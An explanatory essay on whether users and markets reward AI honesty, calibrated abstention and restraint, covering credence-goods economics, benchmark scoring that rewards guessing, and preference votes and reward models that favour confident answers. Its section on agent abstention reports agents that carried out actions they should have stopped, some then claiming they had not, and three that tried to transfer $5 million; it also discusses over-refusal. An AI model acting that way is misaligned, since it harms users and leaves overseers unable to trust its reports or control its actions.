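# Whether Users and Markets Reward Honesty, Calibrated Refusals and Other Alignment Properties

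## What it would mean for a market to reward alignment

An alignment property is a behavioral trait, such as honesty or staying within authorized limits, that makes an AI model do what its users and developers legitimately want. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, sell access to them, and customers can compare rival products on their own work. If a new model writes better code, programmers can discover this by using it and shift their spending to it. Sales therefore provide some evidence of capability that doesn't depend on the developer's claims.

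A market signal is a change in use, spending, price or investment in response to a property of a product, such as a model's honesty or restraint. If a model gained customers because it admitted what it did not know, that would be a signal in favor of honesty. Customers could also leave a frank model for a flattering one, which would be a signal against it. Or there might be no signal, because nobody outside the company could tell whether a model had the property. Alignment research would then lack an outside check that capability research has.

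### The properties in question

Several of these properties are easy to confuse in everyday language. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Calibration is how closely the confidence a model's answers convey matches how often they are right. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model that does not know the answer can abstain, which means declining to answer for that reason, or hedge, which means answering while expressing uncertainty.

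Refusal and abstention both leave the user without an answer, but for different reasons. A model refuses when it or its safeguards judge a request harmful or forbidden. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Staying within authorized limits matters most for agents, which are models that carry out many steps with software tools. An agent with this property does not delete files, spend money or enter other systems without permission.

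All of these concern the model's behavior, which people often confuse with the security of customers' data. A hospital may choose a supplier because the contract forbids the supplier to keep patient records, but that choice is not evidence of whether the model invents drug dosages. The two issues sometimes overlap. An agent that leaks records because a stranger hid instructions in an email has both a behavior problem and a security problem. The company's public conduct is also separate from the model's behavior. Customers may buy from a developer because they like its politics or its warnings about AI, without learning anything about how its model behaves.

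### What a buyer can see, and when

Economists sort the qualities of products by when the buyer can judge them. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restated his 1970 distinction between search and experience qualities. The buyer can judge a search quality, such as the style of a dress, by inspecting the product before purchase. The buyer can judge an experience quality, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only after purchase, so the buyer's main power over the seller is deciding whether to buy again. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. For example, a patient whose appendix has been removed generally cannot tell whether the operation was necessary.

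*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two senses of "credence good" in the later literature. In one, buyers can tell how well the product served them but do not know what they needed, like a driver whose car runs again after a repair twice as large as necessary. In the other, buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with dolphin-friendly tuna, which tastes the same as other tuna.

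In the classic example, from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), a used-car market fails because buyers cannot observe quality. Suppose that quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every car is worth more to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But because buyers cannot observe x, all cars must sell at one price p. Only owners of cars with x below p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The average car is then worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so nobody trades. If both sides could see the quality, and buyers had enough money, trade would bring an average gain of half a unit per car.

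Akerlof chose his numbers to make the market collapse completely, but his general claim is milder. When buyers judge goods by their average quality, sellers as a group get most of the return on good quality, so each seller has a reason to offer something worse. He applied this to dishonesty, arguing that its cost includes both the losses of the people cheated and the loss of the honest business it drives out.

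The AI market has not collapsed, since customers buy models for things they can see, like working code. But it may still fail to reward alignment. Customers can't see that a developer has spent months making its agents report their mistakes truthfully, so a rival that skips this work can charge the same price.

Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing as ways markets cope with hidden quality. He noted that a brand lets customers retaliate, because they can stop buying. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied this threat in a setting where no court enforces the contract and only the risk of losing the customer's business keeps a seller to its promises. The threat works only if customers eventually learn that the seller broke its promise. Advertising is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Nelson pointed out that the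 maker of a stomach remedy has reason to call it the most soothing even if it is the least soothing on sale. A developer likewise has reason to call its latest model its most honest, whether or not it is.

Experiments suggest that the remedies are uneven. Dulleck and his co-authors ran a market game with 936 participants in which sellers knew which of two qualities a buyer needed and buyers did not. They switched four conditions on and off:

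- liability, a rule that the seller must supply a sufficient quality;
- verifiability, which stopped sellers from charging for a quality they had not supplied;
- reputation, which let buyers recognize sellers they had dealt with before;
- competition, which let buyers choose among sellers.

Liability made a large difference to efficiency, while verifiability made a small difference at best and reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still often supplied too little. Buyers in this game learned from their payoffs whether the purchase had solved their problem, which buyers of AI agents cannot always do. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) presents a more pessimistic theoretical model, in which no equilibrium is free of fraud.

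*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied the lemons problem in AI systems. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake, and could delegate any decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Without information about the systems, people delegated too little when three of the ten were bad and too much when nine were. They learned only slightly, although they found out after every decision whether it had been correct. An accuracy label helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, even though a third of the bad systems also carried the favorable label.

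The experiment probably makes learning harder than it is in real life, because the pool changed after every decision and nobody could stay with a system that had worked. But "quality" here meant accuracy and the quality of the training data, and expressly excluded alignment with human values. Users are rarely shown the correct answer right after an alignment failure.

### Costs that fall on other people

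Even buyers who know exactly how a model behaves may not care whether it is aligned, because its behavior can create externalities, which are harms or benefits to people other than the buyer and the seller. If a model helps a customer write fraudulent emails, the customer is satisfied and the developer collects its fee, but the recipients are harmed. A refusal would protect the recipients and annoy the customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

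The same property can be easier or harder for users to check depending on the task. They will quickly notice a false number in an invoice but may never notice a false sentence in a history essay.

| Property | Example of a failure | When the buyer can find out | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hallucination, on a checkable task | A wrong invoice total | Soon after use | The buyer |
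| Calibration | Answers that sound certain and are wrong one time in five | After many answers, if someone keeps score | The buyer |
| Avoiding over-refusal | No help with a harmless request | At once | The buyer |
| Well-placed refusal | Help with a fraud | At once, but the buyer wanted the help | Strangers |
| Freedom from sycophancy | Praise for a bad business plan | Late or never | Mostly the user |
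| Staying within authorized limits | An agent copies files without permission | Perhaps never | The buyer, or the people in the files |

Over-refusal is the most visible failure in the table, and all of the harm falls on the buyer, so one would expect it to lose developers the most business. A missing refusal may not lose the developer any customers. This difference alone could push a developer toward a more permissive model.

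### When a signal would be informative

Purchases are useful evidence about an alignment property only if the buyer notices the property, attributes it to the model, is harmed when it is missing, and can switch to something else.

A market can easily penalize a model that gets an invoice total wrong. A bookkeeper notices the error, traces it to the model by checking the scanned document, spends an hour fixing it, and can try another product next month. It is harder for a market to penalize an agent that copies customer records into a folder it had no permission to use. Nothing breaks, so nobody notices. If the records leak a year later, the company may blame an employee or a contractor, and much of the harm falls on the people in the records. By then the company may also have built its software around the agent, which would make switching expensive.

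The four conditions assume that the buyer wants the property. That is a safe assumption with invoices but not with flattery, because a user may notice the praise, know that it comes from the model, and return for more.

### Market forces, liability and regulation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gave an early account of when companies have reason to develop AI responsibly. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They used "responsible development" to cover the alignment properties above as well as security against misuse and effects on society at large.

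The standard case for markets is that if companies know how safe their products are, and customers can find out, customers who prefer safety will avoid unsafe products or pay less for them. Companies that sell unsafe products will also lose their reputations. Where customers lack the information, or the harm falls on outsiders, liability law can make the company pay afterwards and regulation can set requirements beforehand.

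They think each of these may be weak for AI. Customers cannot inspect a neural network, just as they cannot evaluate aviation software. Developers may be overconfident because they do not fully understand their systems' decisions. Harm often falls on third parties. For example, a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial hurts the defendants, not the court that bought it. Liability is limited because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Regulators would need detailed technical knowledge, and companies can move to another country to avoid regulation.

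Competition can make this worse. If being first is valuable, a company may spend less on safety to move faster, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. They may all end up in about the same positions, with riskier products. Askell and her co-authors argued that drug companies, which also profit from speed, avoid this race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market forces already make them bear more of the cost of failure. The argument that companies will race holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they conceded that it might not in AI. They also assumed that companies care only about profit, which they thought false but useful as a worst case.

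More recent theory is mixed. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled one developer that sells a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of accidents, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs relative to its rivals'. The developer may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit when bargaining over fees. The result is hopeful for ordinary errors whose costs fall on the firm that deploys the model, but Tsoy left out catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumed that the buyer bears the cost of accidents, which is the condition that matters most here.

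*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) offers a different hope. Even if no company's model has quite the user's goals, a user who consults several models may do as well as with one perfectly aligned model, provided that some weighted mixture of the companies' goals comes close to the user's. This requires the models' errors to fall on different sides of what the user wants. If every company had trained its model to flatter, no mixture of those models would give frank advice.

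### How to tell what people prefer

The remaining practical problem is finding out what users want. Their stated preferences are what they say they want, for instance in a survey, and their revealed preferences are what they choose or pay for. These can differ, as when someone asks for blunt criticism but keeps using the assistant that praises everything.

Developers also collect preference votes, in which a person sees two answers and picks the one they prefer. They use these votes to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will like, and then use its scores to train another model. If voters like confident answers and do not check them, this training can make that model sound more confident without making it more accurate.

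In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users a changed version of the product and compares their behavior with that of other users. Because the assignment is random, a difference in how often people return is good evidence that the change caused it, but much weaker evidence that the change was good for them. Purchases show what people are willing to spend money on, but they depend on price, speed, habit and the model's coding skill as well as its honesty, so anyone who credits a sale to honesty has to rule out the other factors.

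## How benchmark scoring penalizes "I don't know"

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Buyers can't inspect a model for honesty before paying for it, but they can compare its benchmark scores with those of other models. This makes an otherwise hidden quality partly what Nelson called a search quality, one that buyers can judge before they buy.

Customers seem to pay attention to benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, and VentureBeat reports that developers and enterprise buyers watch its rankings closely. Version 4.0 of the index dropped three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. Nobody has shown how many sales a higher score brings, but if buyers use scores to shortlist models, developers have a commercial reason to train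 for whatever the scoring rule rewards.

### Why a guess never loses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that the usual way of scoring benchmarks rewards bluffing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. On most benchmarks a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 points on average by giving it and 0 by abstaining. Answering has the higher expected score whenever the model's confidence is above zero.

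*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so if a benchmark gives zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", guessing still has the higher expected score.

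Kalai and colleagues use the marking rule to explain why hallucinations persist, but they trace the origin of hallucinations to pretraining, when developers train a model to reproduce the statistics of a huge body of text. They proved that the model's rate of false statements after this stage is at least roughly twice its error rate at the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model can't sort the ones it has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but this lowers its benchmark scores.

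Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, also blame benchmark scoring, but argue that no amount of training could remove hallucination completely. For any collection of models that can be listed, they construct a question that each model gets wrong. Their proof counts every reply that differs from the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise admitted ignorance wouldn't be very useful, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it would never hallucinate.

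Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks to see how common the usual rule was in mid-2025. Eight came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with some factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer.

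Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but developers were advertising their results on these. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI had also published results on both. Better measures already existed. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models, but its main ranking used accuracy alone.

### Charging for wrong answers

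Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" still earns 0. For a model with confidence c, the expected score from answering is then c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when c is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, the deduction for a wrong answer is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which does not fit its formula.) A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At t = 0, there is no deduction and the usual rule applies.

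Deducting points for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems are tested on 1,000 questions and both answer the same 600 correctly. System A guesses on the other 400 and gets 80 right, while system B abstains on them.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 680 | 600 |
| Wrong | 320 | 0 |
| Abstained | 0 | 400 |
| Score if errors are free | 680 | 600 |
| Score if each error costs 1 point | 360 | 600 |

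Even a deduction of a quarter of a point per error would erase A's lead, because its 320 errors would cancel the 80 points it gained by guessing.

Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have worked this way. Older hallucination tests also deducted points, but most did not state how many. A cautious model then does better than a bold one only if the hidden penalty is heavy enough, so the test partly measures whether the developer guessed the penalty. If the threshold is in the question, the same model can adapt to each value. Kalai and colleagues also want the deductions added to widely used benchmarks, because they argue that another hallucination test would achieve little while all the other benchmarks still reward guessing.

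In SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, a reply can be correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions as possible correctly with as few errors as possible. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's 2025 post about the Kalai paper, compared two small OpenAI models from that year on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

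The older model's accuracy is two points higher, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each error subtracted a point, the older model would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4. Even the newer model would have scored higher by abstaining on everything, because it was wrong on 26 of the 48 questions it answered. The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so we can't tell from these figures how much accuracy a developer would lose by training a model to abstain.

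### A benchmark that deducts for errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test from Artificial Analysis that penalizes wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100 and abstaining loses no points. This is the same as setting t = 0.5.

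The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. In the example above, system A got 68% of the questions right but has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it answered the other 32% wrongly instead of abstaining. System B has a rate of 0%.

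This reversal appeared in the results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* on November 1, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 68%, but its net score was 46, which implies that it got 22% wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on net score with 54 and had a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. A model can also get a very low hallucination rate by abstaining often. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but it was not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

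In April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis listed was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. It should hardly affect the hallucination rate, which leaves out correct answers, so the fall from 17% to 4% is probably a real improvement. There is also little sign that developers have trained on the published questions, since the average difference between scores on the public and private questions was 0.2 points across 86 models.

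Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives this benchmark 15% of the weight in version 5.0 of the overall index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for 1 minus the hallucination rate. System A would get 6.8 index points from it and system B would get 11, so abstaining can now raise a system's score in a ranking that buyers watch. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about two points more than Claude Fable 5.1. Still, raising accuracy by ten percentage points adds one point to the index, twice as much as cutting the hallucination rate by ten.

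A buyer who looks only at the total can't see any of this. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka (2026) explains that his online gallery of model designs shows the total and scores for four categories. The hallucination rate makes up a fifth of one category. When the benchmark appeared, The Decoder noted that MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did badly on it because they hallucinated so often, even though they did well on the overall index of the time.

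### Whether models abstain when they should

New scoring rules give developers a reason to change their models, but current models may not respond to a penalty merely stated in their instructions. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from each of 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They told the models that a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0, and that they should abstain if no option was valid. To rule out ignorance, they separately examined the questions that each model had solved in every run of the original test. Even on those, GPT-5 picked a wrong option 10% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 19% and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano 46%.

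The size of the penalty made almost no difference. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on about 13% of these questions whether an error cost half a point, one point or two points. This is only limited evidence against the threshold proposal, because with 4 points for a right answer, those penalties correspond to thresholds of just 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that mistakenly believed one of the options was right would have answered at all three. The wording of the instructions mattered more. Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate of wrong picks rose from 9% to 31% when the instructions mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong.

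Developers can train for calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) had models state a numerical confidence with each answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time can expect a reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.2 if it states 100%. The most likely answer still earns the highest expected reward, so the reward doesn't favor less accurate answers. The paper reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

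Agents need a broader kind of restraint, because acting on a bad guess can delete a file or send money. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "abstention" to mean refusing, asking for clarification or holding back an action that would be wrong or unjustified. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other differs in one detail, such as a missing instruction or a conflict between two records, that should make the agent stop. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

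The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, 91.7% versus 43.6%. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank it above Opus 4.7, the only model that was better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

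Successive Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. A benchmark that measures only completion would show the second pattern as an improvement.

Some failures were worse than a wrong answer. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it went ahead and then claimed that it had not. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. When the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the agents that failed had already read it in a tool's output and carried on, so being better at spotting problems would not have been enough to stop them.

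### How far the remedy has spread

Developers and testers have adopted part of the proposal. OpenAI reported abstention and error rates alongside accuracy in GPT-5's system card, the technical document released with the model. Artificial Analysis has gone further. Its version of a legal benchmark gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement.

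The central proposal, that every mainstream benchmark state a threshold, does not seem to have been widely adopted. The overall index still includes a successor to Humanity's Last Exam that marks a single attempt as right or wrong. AA-Omniscience is the kind of separate hallucination test that Kalai and colleagues considered insufficient, although its inclusion in the index addresses part of their complaint. An outside firm publishes the results, so the test also doesn't depend on developers' goodwill.

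There is no good evidence yet that a better score on these tests wins customers. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 differ in much more than their hallucination rates, so if one outsold the other, nobody could say that those rates were the reason. Cohere's Command A+ would be a better test because it had the third-lowest hallucination rate, 14%, but wasn't in the top three on accuracy or net score. If buyers cared a great deal about hallucination, it should have more customers than its price and other scores would predict. Nobody seems to have published the usage figures needed to check this.

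### Whether users would put up with it

In September 2025, Wei Xing objected in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, that users would leave a chatbot that often admitted it didn't know. If he is right, a developer that followed the advice of Kalai and colleagues would score better on the reformed benchmarks but lose business.

People would lose patience with a chatbot that abstained on 52% of their questions, as GPT-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA. But neither model in that comparison got even a quarter of the questions right, so the test is probably much harder than what most people ask. The abstention rate should be lower in ordinary use, and lower still when the model can search the web, although it must still guess or abstain when the search finds nothing.

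The threshold rule also allows guesses. A well-calibrated model would give its best guess when t is 0, so a company could set a low threshold for trivia and a high one for drug doses. A model can also give a less specific answer instead of abstaining. For example, it could say only that Kalai's birthday is in autumn, which is true and gives the user some information. Kalai and colleagues mention omitting doubtful details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty, but their formal argument covers only the choice between answering and abstaining.

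The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by contrast, predicts a huge commercial reward for whoever builds a chatbot that doesn't make things up when it doesn't know the answer. This is compatible with Xing's objection, because customers may dislike both invented answers and missing ones. If so, they would pay for a model that knows more, which rewards capability, and would choose based on honesty only between models that know about the same amount.

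Customers will prefer a model that says "I don't know" over one that guesses wrong only if they notice the wrong answers. A firm that pays for its chatbot's mistakes has reason to prefer an abstention to a wrong answer. Someone who compares two models but never checks the answers may well vote for the one that guessed, because it seems more helpful.

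## How people vote on hedged and confident answers

Preference votes are one of the few ways ordinary users' judgments reach a public ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, a free website where visitors type any question and see answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. Developers care about the results. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) notes that Google's chief scientist cited a high position there as proof of a new model's success.

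Voters don't have to check either answer, and the site never tells them which one was right. This puts a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" at a disadvantage, because it makes the answer look weaker immediately, and if it keeps the reader from acting on a mistake, that happens only after the vote.

### From votes to a rating

Chiang and colleagues convert votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Each model m has a coefficient ξ(m), and the chance that it beats a rival n is:

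P(m beats n) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ(n) − ξ(m)))

Two models with equal coefficients each win half of their contests against each other. The site chooses the coefficients that best fit all the votes, so a model's rating depends on how often it wins and how strong its opponents are.

Suppose a model matches its rival in every way except that it hedges its answers, and it wins only 30% of their contests as a result. The gap between their coefficients is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Earlier versions of the site used the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, the hedging model is 400 × log10(0.7/0.3), or about 147 points, behind.

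The 30% win rate is only an illustration, and it assumes the model hedges in every contest. If the model hedged in one contest out of ten and won half the others, its overall win rate would be 48% and it would lose only about 14 points. A model that hedges only when it is likely to be wrong would therefore lose far fewer points than one that hedges every answer.

A lasting penalty requires many voters to lean the same way, so careless voting can't explain one like this. Random votes pull every win rate toward 50%, and replacing 10% of the votes in the example above with random ones would shrink the penalty from 147 points to about 131. Random votes can still change rankings. When Zhao and colleagues made the same replacement in a set of 55,000 votes from the site, two of the three models they examined moved by five places.

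Tone could easily influence these votes, because people may not agree on which answer is better. Zhao and colleagues also asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. Although the students had clear criteria and unlimited time, their agreement was often close to chance.

### Confident wording hides mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone affects how people judge accuracy. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to be cautious and uncertain for some outputs and authoritative and persuasive for others. One group of crowd workers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a separate group marked errors. The researchers then checked a subset themselves.

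| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers and the most in the cautious ones, the reverse of the true order. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, which most voters don't do.

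Quality scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. Cautious answers got the worst scores, while authoritative ones scored only slightly better than normal answers. In a separate analysis of the quality scores, a refusal to answer lowered them far more than a factual error did.

Honest uncertainty doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the instruction told models to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, and voters had good reason to dislike many of the resulting answers. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it didn't know much about that but could explain how to make regular gin. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Even after Hosking and colleagues removed refusals from the error figures, the cautious answers strayed from the request more often.

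In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 participants read models' answers to exam or trivia questions and estimate the chance that each was right. To separate the effects of tone and length, the researchers varied the stated confidence ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of the explanation in one set of experiments. Participants trusted the answers less as the stated confidence fell. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

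Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a right answer got a higher confidence estimate than a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored about 60%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored 75% to 78%, so these probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that their wording did not convey.

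In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) reported an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. First-person hedges made participants less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it.

Neither experiment asked people which answer they preferred, so the results make it plausible that hedged answers lose votes but don't show that they do. Someone can trust an answer less because of a hedge and still be grateful for the warning.

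### Citations and style control

Citations can also make an answer look more reliable than it is. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a separate section of the Chatbot Arena site to collect 12,652 votes on models that search the web. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for.

Miroyan and colleagues then added these counts to the Bradley-Terry formula. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. On their standardized scale, an answer with a one-unit lead in either kind wins about 57% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Voters apparently noticed that an answer had citations but seldom checked what the cited pages said.

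The result is a correlation, so answers with many irrelevant citations might have been better in some other way. The votes were not arbitrary, though, since three experts who judged 100 of the contests agreed with the voter 68% of the time, excluding ties.

The same method can correct a ranking for style. For one feature x, such as length, the formula becomes:

log-odds that m beats n = ξ(m) − ξ(n) + β × (x(m) − x(n))

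The term β measures how much voters favor longer answers, and the coefficients ξ then compare the models as if their answers were equally long. This correction can matter, since length had a coefficient of 0.33 in Search Arena. The coefficient was less than half as large for simple factual questions, probably because people who want a single fact, such as a date, don't want a long answer.

A style-controlled ranking corrects only for the features its designers measure and include. If they include length and formatting but not confidence, a model can still gain points by sounding sure. The ranking can also overcorrect. Some long answers win because they contain more useful information, and a correction for the number of citations would treat good and irrelevant citations alike. The correction also leaves the original votes unchanged, so a developer that trains on them will still train on voters'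 preference for longer answers.

### How the penalty enters training

People's preferences also shape chatbots through reward models. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four public datasets used to train one such model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. The annotators favored plain statements and marked down uncertainty, but they did not favor answers that announced their certainty.

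In direct comparisons, annotators preferred uncertain texts 9% less often than plain ones. That would be a gap of about 31 Elo points if 9% means percentage points, or about 16 if it means they chose uncertain texts 91% as often as plain ones. Both are far below the 147 in the earlier example. The uncertain texts may also have been worse in other ways, since nobody had written matching versions with and without the hedge.

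The reward model penalized uncertainty much more than annotators did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed uncertainty −1.86. Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula. If that formula applies to these scores, a plain opening would be preferred to an uncertain one more than 99% of the time. A slight preference among annotators may have become a near-certain one in the reward model. However, these openings contained no answer, unlike the complete replies on which developers train reward models.

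Later tests used complete answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached a high or low confidence score to identical responses. Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even when people had originally rejected the response. Because the content was the same, better writing can't explain the difference.

The bias persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that led a prominent leaderboard. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions about mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. A sensible reward model would rank the four possible answers in this order:

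1. right and direct
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

All five tended to reverse the last two, scoring a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. They also picked the right answer over a wrong one 22.6% less often, on average, when the right answer was hedged.

Some evidence suggests that the bias reaches finished chatbots. Zhou and colleagues found that older GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty before training on human preferences, and fewer afterwards. For GPT-3, they could also examine the intermediate stage, where a model learns from example answers, and the reversal came only after that stage. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. They called this finding preliminary because the models differed in more than their preference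 training. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere, whose model sounded the humblest.

The bias toward confident answers is well established in reward models, and there is evidence of a weaker one in human judgments. It is reasonable to infer that the human bias causes the one in reward models, and that both make current chatbots overconfident. But the evidence on finished chatbots comes from models released by 2023, and developers have changed how they train models since then.

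Developers can also reduce the bias in the reward model itself. Fein and colleagues compared reward models' internal activity on hedged and direct answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed the component along that direction before each model computed its score. Afterwards, each model scored direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers higher where it had not. The models' general accuracy hardly changed.

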